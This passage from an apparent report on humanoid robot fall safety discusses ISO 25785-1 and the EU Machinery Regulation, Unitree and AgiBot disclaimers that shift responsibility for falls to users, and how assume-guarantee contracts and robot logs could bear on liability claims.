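ISO 25785-1 may eventually help companies show that they comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* dates the start of the European adoption project to January 2026. The Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), links the project to the regulation but does not mark the standard as harmonised. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

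### Engineering duty and legal liability

The person held responsible for a fall is not always the one best able to prevent it. *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, a safety document for Unitree humanoids published by the distributor Legit, states that the user "assumes full responsibility for use and its consequences", but it does not provide the information the user needs to prevent a fall. For example, a user who does not know the G1's allowed velocity range cannot design a planner to stay within it.

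AgiBot's *Risk Warning and Safety Precautions for Motion Control Development* is more explicit about the risk. It warns developers who install their own controllers on the A2 that the robot may fall even if they follow the recommended testing process exactly. The warranty does not cover the resulting damage. This exclusion is a reasonable way to divide repair costs, but it does not establish who caused a particular fall.

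Warranty terms and disclaimers also apply mainly between the companies and customers that agree to them. If the robot falls on a bystander, who has agreed to nothing, the outcome of a claim would depend on the country's law and the facts of the accident. Despite its name, an assume-guarantee contract does not decide such a claim either, but it could supply evidence, because it records in advance what each developer promised, and the robot's logs can show whether the commands stayed within the agreed limits.
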